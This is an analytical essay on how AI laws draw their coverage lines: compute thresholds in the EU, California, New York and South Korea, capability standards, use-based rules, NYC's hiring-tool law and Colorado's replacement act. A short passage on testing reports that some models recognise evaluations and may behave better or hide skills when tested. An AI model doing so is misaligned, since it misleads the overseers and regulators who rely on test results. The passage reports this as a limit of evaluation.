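Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Training one with 405 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion tokens takes 6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12), or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The second model takes about six times the compute because it has nearly six times as many parameters and trains on almost the same amount of text.

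The Commission also accepts an estimate based on hardware, which multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve in practice. Its worked example for the H100, a common chip, assumes a peak of 989 trillion operations a second and 50% use. At that rate, 10^25 FLOP takes about 5.6 million chip-hours, or 10,000 chips running for 23 days. Chip-hours appear on invoices and in data centre records, which an outsider can audit.

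Disputes can still arise over which computing to include. For the top tier, the Commission counts nearly everything that adds to the model's abilities, including later fine-tuning (further training on more specialised material). It also counts the computing used to generate synthetic training data, unless the data are publicly accessible. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, all 100 count. Generating the samples can take more compute than training on the ten. Generating a token takes only a forward pass, which is about a third of the compute needed to train on it, but with a generator the same size as the model, the 100 samples still use 200 units of compute for every 60 used in training.

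Testing the finished model does not count, and neither do failed experiments that only taught the engineers something. When a developer uses a larger "parent" model to teach a smaller one, a technique known as distillation, training the parent does not count either.

Providers' estimates need only be accurate to within 30%, in their best judgement. A provider that honestly reports 8.5 × 10^24 may have used as much as 1.1 × 10^25. A company close to the line may therefore not know for certain which side it is on, even though the line is exact.

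### The European lines

The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model does not specify how wide a range of tasks a model must be able to perform. The Commission's guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, as text or speech, or can turn text into images or video. The consultation draft of April 2025 had proposed 10^22, but the Commission raised the figure because the smaller models among its original examples came from universities and research non-profits, which it considered unrepresentative of the models the Act should cover.

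To set the figure, the Commission started from a recital in the Act that treats models with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data as general-purpose. It looked at eight widely used models of around that size and found that their training compute ranged from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23. Because compute depends on training data as well as size, a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens falls below the threshold, while one with 600 million parameters and 36 trillion tokens falls above it.

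A Commission spokesperson quoted in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* called the test for general-purpose models fairly straightforward. The article also reports that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks large models, had identified at least 201 models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and another 126 that might have been. However, the guidelines are not binding, and they describe the line as "indicative". A speech transcription model trained with 10^24 FLOP meets the test because it can produce text, but the Commission would exclude it because it can do only one narrow task. In exceptional cases, a model below the line can qualify if it is general enough.

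The Act itself sets the line for the top tier at a cumulative 10^25 FLOP. The 70-billion-parameter model above is therefore general-purpose but below the top tier, and the 405-billion-parameter model is presumed to be in it. A provider has to estimate a model's total compute before the main training run and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the line, even if training has not finished.

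A provider below the line must keep counting its training compute. If the developer of the 70-billion-parameter model later spent another 4 × 10^24 FLOP on synthetic data and fine-tuning, the model's total would reach 1.03 × 10^25 and the developer would have to notify. The developer could not avoid this by calling the result a new model, because the final guidelines treat all later development by the original provider as part of the same model's life, as Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) notes.

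Under the one-third rule, another company that modifies the model becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. The Commission made the threshold relative because training on the same additional data takes more compute for a larger model. For a dense model, a third of the original compute corresponds to a third of the original tokens. A recruitment company that adapted the 70-billion-parameter model would have to train it on more than 5 trillion tokens to become the provider of a new model. If it used 10 billion tokens of CVs and job descriptions, it would use 4.2 × 10^21 FLOP, or 0.07% of the original compute, and would have no duties as a model provider, though it would still be the provider of a high-risk hiring system.

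A modifier that does not know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. That is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a systemic-risk model and 3.3 × 10^22 for any other general-purpose model. This substitute can be much stricter than the proper limit, which for the 70-billion-parameter model is 2.1 × 10^24, or 63 times the substitute. The recruitment company's modification falls below both limits, but a company that wants to modify a model heavily has good reason to ask the model's developer for the original figure.

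The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach the one-third line and describes it as mainly forward-looking. A modifier that does reach it becomes a new provider, but has to document only its own changes and the data it used for them. If the original was a systemic-risk model, however, the modified model is presumed to be one too, and the modifier takes on the top tier's duties to assess and reduce risk.

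### Compute lines outside the EU

The other compute thresholds now in law are ten times higher than the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The table shows where they stood in early December 2026.

| Law | Compute line | Other conditions | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk models | More than 10^25 FLOP | A presumption, which the provider may contest | Duties since 2 August 2025, fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
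| California, SB 53 | More than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations | Heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | More than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations | Heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue; exempts academic research at accredited colleges in the state | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
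| South Korea, AI Basic Act | At least 10^26 FLOP | The system must also represent the state of the art | In force since 22 January 2026, with a grace period for fines |

The 405-billion-parameter model would be in the EU's top tier but below every other threshold in the table. A model of that size would need about 41 trillion training tokens to reach 10^26.

California and New York count integer operations as well as floating-point ones, so a developer cannot avoid the threshold by using integer arithmetic. Both states include fine-tuning and other later training in the total. Neither has an equivalent of the EU's one-third rule. A "frontier developer" must itself have used, or intend to use, more than 10^26 operations on the model, so on the plain wording a start-up that fine-tunes another company's frontier model remains outside both laws.

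New York reached this position by narrowing its own law. The governor signed the original Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* explains that the original also covered some distilled models, which the final version leaves out. The final version also drops a test based on spending $100 million on compute. The amended text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses almost the same definitions as California's law, so a developer can do one calculation for both states.

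South Korea's threshold is less of a bright line than the others. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) gives it as a cumulative 10^26 FLOP, but ZwillGen's *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* explains that a model must meet every one of several criteria, including that it represents state-of-the-art technology. A developer can calculate a model's compute but has to argue about whether the model is state of the art. Yoo (2026) reported for the news service MLex that the government promised a grace period of at least a year before investigations and fines, so there is little enforcement to learn from yet.

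The United States has no federal threshold. Executive Order 14110, issued in 2023, required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations, but the government has since revoked it. The two state laws still use that figure, and the Korean government cited American practice when it chose the same number.

### The proxy objection and the first-filter reply

The most common objection to compute thresholds is that compute is only a proxy, and the Commission itself calls it an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from the Washington technology policy think tank ITIF, describes the Korean threshold as a blunt obligation and argues for oversight based on how systems perform.

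Ansari (2026) objects more specifically in *Beyond Training* that a developer can get better answers from a finished model without adding training compute, by letting it reason for longer or by sampling many answers and keeping the best. In Ansari's illustration, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in one design might take only 10^24 in another that makes up the difference when it runs. How closely compute still tracks capability has to be measured, but the example shows how a model could fall well below every threshold in the table and still match one that crosses them all.

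Defenders mostly accept that compute is a proxy. Belfield agrees that tying scrutiny directly to capabilities would be better in principle. But developers often discover what a model can do only after training it, or even after releasing it, and by then somebody may have misused or stolen it. On this view, crossing the line shows only that a model deserves a closer look, and the tests that follow show whether it is dangerous. Ansari, from the critics' side, similarly considers compute lines useful for picking out models to examine but insufficient as a system of regulation.

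The reply that later testing can correct a compute threshold's errors works better against over-inclusion than under-inclusion. Testing can clear a harmless model that crossed the line, with some wasted effort, but it cannot catch a dangerous model that never reached it. Another route into the tier can help, such as the European Commission's power to designate models itself. SB 53 has no such route. According to its findings, models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks, and the state may then need more legislation.

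The description "first filter" fits California's law less well than some others, because no official there examines a model that has crossed the line and releases it from the duties. Instead, large developers set their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, test their models against them and publish summaries of the results. The line determines which developers must do this.

Belfield's defence depends on two further conditions. First, computing power must continue to drive progress. Belfield says the case would weaken considerably if algorithms improved enough to replace computing power. Second, the line must rise over time so that it still covers only a few models. By Belfield's figures, GPT-2 took about 2 × 10^21 FLOP to train and GPT-4 about 2 × 10^25, a ten-thousandfold increase. At that pace, a fixed line soon covers companies it was not meant to cover.

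Raising the threshold brings back some of the discretion that a fixed number was supposed to remove. The European Commission can change the 10^25 figure through a delegated act, which is legislation it adopts itself under powers the Act gives it. In California, only the Legislature can change the threshold. This leaves officials less room for favouritism, but every adjustment needs a new bill. The state technology department's first recommendations on the definitions are due by 1 January 2027.

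## The case for open standards

Legislators could write an open standard that describes the harms they want to prevent, instead of setting a number and changing it every few years. A statute might require safety measures for any model that would substantially help someone attack a power grid, and for any system that seriously affects a person's income, liberty or health. Supporters argue that legislators know fairly well which harms they want to prevent but have little idea which systems will cause them, so a threshold or a list is a guess. When the guess goes out of date, a small model with a new and dangerous skill stays outside the law until somebody amends it, while the developer of an enormous model that only sorts photographs of galaxies has to meet safety duties. Under a standard, that developer would have a complete defence if the model could not hurt anyone, which a bare numerical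 threshold does not allow.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1995), in *Problems with Rules*, traced such failures to the way rules work. A rule decides a whole class of cases in advance, without close attention to their details, so it gets some wrong, and it makes more mistakes as circumstances change. Sunstein also saw problems in "rulelessness", where officials decide everything afresh, so he suggested letting officials and citizens openly soften a rule's hard edges, as a school might accept a late application from a child who had been in hospital. He also favoured rules that give people rights without dictating the result, as tradable pollution permits do. He wanted lawmakers to compare rules and standards field by field, which could produce different answers for hiring tools and frontier models.

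### How precision can reduce certainty

The Australian criminologist John Braithwaite argued in *Rules and principles* (2002) that the usual worry about standards, that nobody can predict how a regulator will apply them, holds for some activities but not others. Precise rules give more certainty when the activity is simple and stable and little money is at stake. When it is complex, changing and lucrative, he argued, broad principles give more certainty, and a binding principle illustrated by non-binding rules gives more still. *Constructing Compliance* (Picciotto, 2004), a paper on international tax avoidance, supports this combination and proposes extending it to the whole tax code.

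A vaguer law could be more predictable, partly because precise codes can contain so many rules. Braithwaite and Braithwaite (1995), in *The Politics of Legalism*, compared nursing home regulation in Australia, which used a few dozen broad standards, with that in the United States, which used hundreds of specific rules. They found that inspectors do not necessarily enforce precise rules more consistently than vague standards, and that making part of a body of law more reliable can make the whole less reliable. Suppose a code has 500 rules, an inspector has time to check 50, and a home breaks ten. Two inspectors who each pick 50 rules at random will find one breach each on average. About nine times out of ten, their reports will have no breach in common, even if both correctly applied every rule they checked.

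This is a stronger argument against long lists than against a single number. A provider that has to work through some 20 product safety laws to classify one machine has the same problem as the inspectors, while a developer only has to compare its compute with 10^25 FLOP.

Detailed rules also leave gaps. Australian income tax law did not normally allow deductions for capital expenses, so Parliament eventually created more than 30 special regimes, starting with industrial plant and later including buildings, film copyrights and telephone connections to rural land. Greg Pinder, in *The coherent principles approach to tax law design*, an Australian Treasury article from the mid-2000s, points out that this method provides no rule for the next kind of asset. A single principle could have spread the deduction for any non-private expense with benefits beyond the year of spending over the years that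 benefited. Annex III of the AI Act, which is extended one use at a time, has the same weakness. Pinder was defending a drafting method that his own department had developed and had so far used for only three measures.

David Weisbach, an American tax scholar, added the problem of avoidance in *Formalism in the Tax Law* (1999). Every precise rule treats some odd cases wrongly. In most fields these cases stay rare, but in tax, advisers go looking for them. If a rule mistakenly exempts one unusual kind of transaction, companies will restructure ordinary deals to resemble it, and the error becomes common. Legislators then close the gap with another rule, which has odd cases of its own. Picciotto borrows the legal scholar Doreen McBarnet's term "creative compliance" for obeying the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose. Weisbach proposed a broad standard against abuse, which lets the rules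 stay simple because they no longer have to anticipate every scheme.

Developers can avoid training-compute thresholds in similar ways. A developer could spend 5 × 10^25 FLOP on a parent model that it never sells, use it to teach a smaller model, and release only the smaller one. If the smaller model's total, including the teaching, is 8 × 10^24 FLOP, it falls below the European threshold no matter how much of the parent's ability it has. Developers also distil models for good engineering reasons, mainly to make them cheaper to run, and regulators can't tell from a compute count whether a developer was trying to avoid the rules. They wouldn't need to know under a standard based on what the released model can do.

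Standards can lose this advantage, though. British courts once held that a company was resident for tax where its "central management and control" lay. In *De Beers v Howe* (1906), the House of Lords decided that this was London, where the directors met, although the company's mines and head office were in Kimberley, South Africa. Companies could plan around a test that depended on where directors took decisions. By the 1970s, as Picciotto recounts, multinationals were placing financing and insurance affiliates offshore, under offshore boards, to cut their British tax. Developers could avoid a capability standard in a similar way if a regulator always relied on the same benchmark, because they would soon know which score to stay under.

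### The capability standard in the AI Act

The AI Act already contains a capability standard, although its compute threshold gets more attention. Article 51 puts a general-purpose model in the top tier if it has "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3 defines as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. Passing 10^25 FLOP only creates a presumption that a model has them.

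That definition ranks models against each other instead of setting a level of danger. This lets it keep up with new models without amendment. But a model that could help someone design a pathogen in 2026 will not be safer in 2029 just because better models exist, and on a literal reading the definition would no longer cover it. It is also unclear how many models count as the most advanced, or how to treat a model that leads in writing code but lags in everything else.

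The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts. Annex XIII lists seven criteria for the decision.

| Criterion in Annex XIII | What a regulator would measure | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | The count of adjustable numbers in the finished model | Some designs use only a fraction of their parameters for each token |
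| Quality or size of the training data | Tokens, and perhaps the share of duplicates or specialist material | Quality has no agreed unit |
| Training compute | FLOP, or the cost, time or energy of training | Says little about gains made after training |
| Types of input and output | What the model accepts and produces, compared with the best models of the same type | Needs a separate state of the art for text, images, biological sequences and so on |
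| Benchmarks and evaluations | Tasks done without extra training, ability to learn new ones, autonomy, and available tools | Scores depend on how hard the testers try |
| Reach in the EU market | Registered business users in the EU, with high impact presumed from 10,000 | The developer of a downloadable model may not know who uses it |
| Registered end users | User accounts | The Annex gives no figure |

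Energy and cost are useful mainly as a check on the provider's own count of training compute. If each H100 chip draws its rated 700 watts, the 5.6 million chip-hours needed for 10^25 FLOP use roughly 3.9 gigawatt-hours, not counting cooling. A provider that reported 2 × 10^24 FLOP but paid for 10 gigawatt-hours of training would need to explain the discrepancy.

The criterion on inputs and outputs includes biological sequences as an example, and a model trained on DNA or proteins may well be the best of its kind with far less compute than a chat model. But the Commission can designate only general-purpose models. It would probably exclude a model that only designs proteins as too narrow, as it does speech transcription models.

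Only the criterion on benchmarks and evaluations concerns capability directly. To measure autonomy, a regulator could give the model software tasks of increasing length and record the longest it finishes without help. To measure adaptability, the regulator could count how many examples the model needs before it can do an unfamiliar task. The reference to tools matters because a model may fail a task on its own but complete it with a web browser and a program for running code. A regulator worried about misuse would have to test the model with the best tools a user could plausibly attach.

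Annex XIII does not weight its criteria. Suppose two models were each trained with about 8 × 10^24 FLOP. One matches the best models at finding software flaws and has 300 business users, while the other is mediocre at everything and has 60,000. A compute threshold alone would cover neither. Under Annex XIII, the Commission could designate the first for its capabilities and at least consider the second for its reach, though the second model's provider could reply that popularity is not a danger. Neither company could have calculated the result in advance. Because the decision concerns a single named company, it also encourages the lobbying that fixed thresholds are meant to prevent.

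### What California's advisers recommended

In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed a bill on the most advanced AI models and asked three experts to study the subject. Their working group's report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), sorts possible thresholds by what they measure.

A law can base its coverage on the developer's characteristics, such as its number of employees, as American workplace safety law does when it partly exempts firms with ten or fewer from keeping injury records. It can use the resources needed to build the model, such as training compute. It can use tests of the model itself, much as American law limits lead in children's products to 100 parts per million. Or it can use impact, as the EU's Digital Services Act does when it puts heavier duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users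 in the EU.

Bommasani and colleagues recommend starting with the measure that matches the legislators' aim. A law meant to prevent misuse of a dangerous skill should be based on tests of that skill, and a law meant to prevent large-scale disruption on how widely people use the model. They reject generic measures of the developer, such as headcount, because some very influential AI companies are small, while a huge company in another industry may only be experimenting with AI.

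The working group accepts that compute has two main strengths, since developers can estimate it before training and outsiders may be able to check it, but concludes that legislators should not use it alone. Models for different kinds of content, such as text and images, use vastly different amounts, and more efficient algorithms may force legislators to revise a compute threshold very often. Compute also predicts risk poorly because it takes no account of how a company releases its model or how many people adopt it. It has recently become a worse measure because developers now use more of their compute when the model runs, and because distillation and synthetic data complicate the count. If legislators use compute at all, the working group thinks it may work best as an easy first screen for models that deserve closer scrutiny.

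SB 53, which California passed three months later, followed only part of this advice. It requires an annual review of its definitions, in line with the working group's view that legislators must be able to replace a measure as well as update its value. But it defines frontier developers by compute alone.

### What testing can and cannot show

The measures that best fit the rules' aim are available last. Bommasani and colleagues note that a developer gets evaluation results only after developing a model and learns about the model's impact only after release. If a test after training puts the model in the top tier, the developer can no longer follow rules on how to choose the training data.

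Defenders of standards can reply that duties need not all start at once. Tests before release can trigger the duties that concern release. For earlier duties, the law could cover any model that its developer expects, or ought to expect, to have the capability. Developers already forecast the performance of large models from smaller trial runs, though these forecasts are more accurate for average performance than for whether a particular skill will appear. A thief could still copy the model before testing is finished.

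Tests are also incomplete. A model that succeeds at a harmful task in 2% of attempts has an 18% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, and a 98% chance in 200. A tester who tries ten times will probably record that the model cannot do the task, while an attacker who can check each result and keep trying will probably succeed. Better tools or instructions, or a little extra training, can raise the success rate further.

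Some models can also recognise a test, and testers have seen models remark in their written reasoning that a scenario looks artificial. If a model suspects a test and therefore behaves better than usual or hides a skill, the result is misleading. Testers can use more realistic scenarios, and they can also train a copy of the model on the task itself, which makes a skill harder to hide, but neither method guarantees an accurate score.

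Capability tests are much better evidence for putting a model into a risk tier than for keeping it out. If a model completes a harmful task, it has the skill, but a failure may only mean that the testers gave up too early.

Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that it is unsettled which risk evaluations are trustworthy enough to use in law. They look to pre-release testing by the American and British government institutes, companies' own dangerous-capability thresholds, and outside auditors. One advantage of evaluations over compute is that an outsider with access to the model can repeat them.

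### Who applies the standard

A small regulator cannot test every model. If a proper evaluation took three people five weeks, testing the at least 201 models that Epoch AI has identified above 10^23 FLOP would take about 67 person-years. The work would never end, because developers keep updating their models. Testing only the few models at the frontier is manageable, and a quick screen would help the regulator find them.

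The more common solution is to let companies apply the standard themselves and have the regulator check some of their decisions. New York City's law on automated hiring tools, for example, lets employers judge whether a tool influences their decisions enough for the law to apply. Bommasani and colleagues cite the city's experience as a warning about what they call "null compliance". An outsider who finds no published audit cannot tell whether the employer broke the law or decided that it did not apply.

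*Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Accounting Standards* (Schantl and Wagenhofer, 2021) presents a mathematical model of a similar trade-off in financial reporting. Principles give investors more relevant information but are harder to enforce. A legislator that chooses a capability standard therefore also has to fund inspectors, or the companies that follow it will mainly be those that want to comply.

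It also helps if companies and regulators already agree on what the standard is for. Picciotto argues that even the core meaning of a rule depends on a shared view of its purpose. The law firm Gowling WLG gives the example of solicitors, whose regulator's principles-based approach succeeds largely because most solicitors already sense which conduct is questionable. The firm doubts that AI companies have that common culture yet, but thinks principles may still be the least bad option because rigid rules quickly become outdated in such a fast-moving field.

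### Guidance, safe harbours and advance rulings

Companies still need to plan, and open standards usually come with something more definite. A UK government comparison of goal-based and rule-based regulation found that pure versions of either are rare, and that goals often come with non-binding guidelines and safe harbours. It also found little empirical work on how the two approaches perform, so the claims on both sides rest mostly on theory and single cases.

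Guidance is the lightest addition to a principle. In what Pinder calls "unfolding", Parliament enacts the principle, and notes, examples and rulings then explain how it applies. One Australian provision lets employees keep a tax deferral after a takeover if their new shares can reasonably be regarded as "matching" the old ones, and a note lists market value as one factor. A note to a capability standard could similarly explain that finding and exploiting unknown software flaws without human help counts towards dangerous capability. Pinder warns that too much guidance in the legislation itself could make the law longer and more complex, and could even make the principle's meaning less certain.

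A safe harbour is a set of conditions that guarantees favourable treatment. A regulator might announce that a model is outside the top tier if it was trained with less than 10^24 FLOP and scores below a published level on named tests. Small developers could stop worrying about being in the top tier. Other developers would design models to meet the conditions, so the regulator would need the power to withdraw protection from a model that met them but was plainly dangerous. Developers close to the limits would then be uncertain again, but most developers would not be close.

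Advance rulings give more certainty to the company that asks. Australian tax law has had a part on rulings since 2005, and its stated aim is to reduce uncertainty for people who assess their own tax, according to a presentation from BRITACOM, an international network of tax authorities. A taxpayer describes a planned transaction, and the tax commissioner replies with a view that binds the tax office if the taxpayer does what it described. Such rulings would suit many systems that may or may not fall under the AI Act. The bank with the five-number credit formula could submit its formula and learn whether it counts as AI, and a published answer would help other banks. Pinder warns, however, that people may flood the office issuing the rulings with questions about obvious cases.

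Advance rulings are less useful for a model still in planning, because its capabilities are not yet known. A regulator could rule that the model stays out of the top tier as long as it scores below a stated level on certain tests, repeated after every major update. The developer could then plan around that level, but only once the regulator had chosen tests it trusted.

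## The case for covering uses or developers rather than models

Compute thresholds and capability standards both classify models. Some critics think the law should list uses instead, because the same model can be used to write a birthday poem or reject a rental application, and only the applicant needs protection. Other critics would regulate the companies that build the most advanced AI, much as banking law regulates banks.

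The argument for covering uses draws on ordinary law, under which an employer that rejects applicants because of their sex breaks the law whether a manager or a program made the choice. A rule about hiring or lending decisions also still applies when a new kind of model is invented, and it can cover a bank's old five-number credit formula as readily as the newest chat assistant. Advocates add that regulating uses leaves developers free to experiment without licences or technical standards. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) report this argument in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* but do not accept it.

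Annex III of the AI Act lists high-risk uses. Such a list suits a CV ranker, which has one purpose, better than a general-purpose assistant, which a customer can use for a new purpose with every request.

### A chat assistant that ranks applicants

If a provider's description of its product decided the risk tier, one sentence in the terms of service could keep any assistant out of the high-risk tier. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) write in *Regulating AI Agents* that it is unsettled whether that description is enough or whether authorities may also look at how customers use the product. They say the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 bring some clarity.

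Under paragraph 12 of that draft, an assistant sold for almost any purpose is high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses. The Commission would check everything the provider publishes or signs, including instructions, contracts, usage policies, sales material and technical documentation. It would apply the rule especially where high-risk uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable, as ranking CVs is for almost any capable assistant.

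Suppose a company sells an assistant "for every task in your business". Its website has a video of a manager using it to choose a new receptionist, but its terms of service forbid using it for employment decisions. Under paragraph 12, the video counts for more than the terms, so the assistant is high-risk. A hotel that buys the assistant and ranks applicants with it is a deployer, and has lighter duties than the company.

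If the company drops the video and repeats the ban on hiring decisions in its manual, contracts and advertising, the assistant is no longer high-risk. If the hotel still uses it to rank applicants, Article 25 may make the hotel the provider. It gives the provider's duties to anyone who puts their own name on a high-risk system already on the market, substantially modifies one so that it stays high-risk, or changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk.

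| What happens | Is the assistant high-risk when sold? | Who has the provider's duties? |
|---|---|---|
| The maker sells it for any task and excludes hiring only in its terms | Yes | The maker |
| The hotel offers that same assistant to other hotels under its own brand | Yes | The hotel, though a contract may allocate the duties differently |
| The maker excludes hiring everywhere, and the hotel sets the assistant up to rank all its applicants | No | The hotel |
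| The maker excludes hiring everywhere, and a manager pastes in 60 CVs once and asks for the best five | No | Unclear |

The last case is unclear because the intended purpose depends on the provider's own materials, which a customer cannot literally change. The draft guidelines also treat "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as outside the intended purpose. If the manager's request is only misuse, nobody has a provider's duties, and 55 people lose a job opportunity because of a ranking that nobody tested for this purpose. If it is a change of purpose, a manager can make the hotel a provider by typing one sentence, and the hotel must then have a risk management system, technical documentation and a conformity assessment. A sensible rule would draw the line at organised use, such as saved instructions or a link to the applications mailbox, but the draft does not do so. The Commission is preparing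 separate guidelines on Article 25.

A hotel that becomes the provider has to document software whose inner workings it cannot inspect. The Digital Omnibus of July 2026, adopted after the Commission had published its draft, amended Article 25(2) to help. As Gardhouse and colleagues explain, the original provider must now hand over enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing. It owes none of this if it has "clearly specified" that customers should not adapt the system into a high-risk one. An original provider that excludes hiring thoroughly enough to satisfy paragraph 12 has probably met that condition too, which leaves the hotel with a provider's duties but no right to this information or access.

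This result is defensible because the hotel ignored a plain warning. A large employer with a legal department will heed such warnings, but a small hotel may never have heard of Article 25, and a duty it doesn't know about does not protect its applicants.

An assistant sold for everything could count as high-risk for school admissions, credit scoring and asylum claims at once, and its provider would have to manage the risks of each. Most providers will probably prefer to rewrite their advertising to avoid this. Coverage under the draft depends on which uses the provider's materials present and exclude. The draft does not expressly require the assistant to refuse when a user asks it to rank people. Two companies could therefore sell the same assistant on the same model and land in different tiers because one worded its marketing more carefully. Paragraph 12 usefully stops a provider from profiting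 from a use it disowns in the small print, but it is less effective at preventing that use.

### Agents that choose their own steps

The difficulty grows with AI agents, systems that plan and carry out a series of actions, such as searching a database or sending emails, with little supervision. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) points out that the EU AI Act has no legal category for agents. The rules that apply depend on the domain an agent works in, its external actions and whose rights those actions affect. A recruitment agent that screens CVs, ranks candidates and drafts rejection emails is high-risk under Annex III. A customer service agent that looks up orders and issues refunds is mainly subject to transparency duties, unless a company connects it to decisions about credit or insurance.

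That method works if somebody has decided in advance what the agent will do. Suppose the hotel's manager tells a general office agent to fill the receptionist post by Friday. The agent opens the mailbox, reads 60 applications, scores them, invites five people and sends 55 refusals. The manager never asked for a ranking and the maker never advertised one, so this use arose only while the agent was running. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act assumes systems with clear boundaries at deployment, fairly stable risks and well-defined roles for the people involved, and that agents strain all of these assumptions.

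Nannini and colleagues would have providers start by listing every external action the agent can take, the data it handles, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. For an agent with access to a calendar and an invoice system, that might take an afternoon. For one that can browse the web and write and run code, nobody could finish the list, and the provider would have to restrict the agent's permissions first. They also conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently satisfy the Act's essential requirements. Classifying such an agent as high-risk would therefore amount to banning it once the duties apply.

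### New York City's test of how much the tool matters

A law about uses must also define how much software has to contribute to a decision before the law applies. The New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* tried to do this by covering tools that "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decisions in hiring and promotion. Employers that use such a tool must commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. The city began to enforce the law on 5 July 2023, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection.

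The department's rules define the phrase narrowly, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). A tool counts if the employer relies only on its output, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion people reached on other grounds.

Suppose an employer combines a program's score with an interview and a written test. If the weights are 34%, 33% and 33%, the program's score is the heaviest criterion and the law applies. If the employer moves one percentage point from the program's score to the interview, the law no longer applies, though hardly any applicant's result would change. The employer would probably still be covered if the program alone had cut 500 applicants to 20 before the interviews. The EU's draft guidelines avoid relying on weights by treating a ranking as high-risk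 even when recruiters can overrule it.

Only the employer knows how much weight it gives a hiring tool's output. For *Null Compliance* (2024), by Lucas Wright, Roxana Muenster and colleagues, 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13. We can't tell from these figures how many of the others broke the law, because an employer that posted nothing may not be covered, which is the null compliance problem that Bommasani and colleagues raise. The study dates from the law's first year of enforcement, so it doesn't tell us how many employers comply today.

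In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit that called the department's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025 "ineffective". According to DLA Piper, 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools never reached the department. The department had identified one problem in 32 published bias audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. The department also had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

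Better wording would not have fixed the 17 missed problems, since those employers had accepted that the law applied and published their audits. Inspecting published audits more closely would not find employers that wrongly decided they were outside the law. The department has agreed to most of the recommendations, including interviews and demonstrations of tools where appropriate, which could help find such employers. The New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also orders a study of how such tools affect employees.

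### Colorado's two attempts

In 2024 Colorado passed the first comprehensive state AI law. It covered "high-risk" systems that made, or were a "substantial factor" in making, a "consequential decision" about a person in fields such as employment and lending. Developers and deployers had to manage the risk of discrimination, and deployers had to write impact assessments. Governor Jared Polis signed it while complaining of its "complex compliance regime". The AI company x.AI later sued to block the law, and the state's attorney general agreed to hold off on enforcing it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). On 14 May 2026 Polis signed a replacement, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless x.AI wins a renewed request for an injunction.

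The Colorado General Assembly's new act, *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), keeps the concept of a consequential decision but drops the category of high-risk systems. It regulates "automated decision-making technology", meaning technology that processes personal data and computes an output used to make or guide a decision about an individual. The act applies when that technology "materially influences" a decision in one of seven fields, including housing, insurance and health care. To do so, the output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for example by scoring or ranking people.

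Lawyers disagree about whether this test is stricter than the old one. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) suggests that the new threshold may be lower, because a factor can be more than trivial without being substantial. ZwillGen considers the new test somewhat narrower. The 2024 act's definition helps explain the disagreement, because a substantial factor only had to assist the decision and be capable of altering it. A landlord might look at a tenant score but reject the applicant because of an unpaid debt. The score could have altered the outcome but did not, so the old act probably covered it and the new one may not. The attorney general may issue rules that define the term further.

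The new act removes one of the earlier doubts about the bank's credit formula, because it covers a program that computes a score from personal data whether or not the program is AI. But the act excludes spreadsheets that need human analysis and do not use machine learning. If the bank keeps its formula in a spreadsheet for loan officers to interpret, the lawyers again have to decide whether weights that a statistician once fitted to past loans count as machine learning.

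Exceptions like this one show how much broad wording about uses can cover. The act lists 14 excluded technologies, including calculators, firewalls and spell-checking, and nine kinds of excluded activity. Ball and Ramakrishnan criticised a Texas bill, HB 1709, for leaving such cases unclear. Under the bill, an employer that advertised a job on social media might have had to write an impact assessment, because the platform's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. Colorado's act explicitly excludes advertising. Legislators will have to keep the list of exceptions up to date, as the Commission does with the uses in Annex III.

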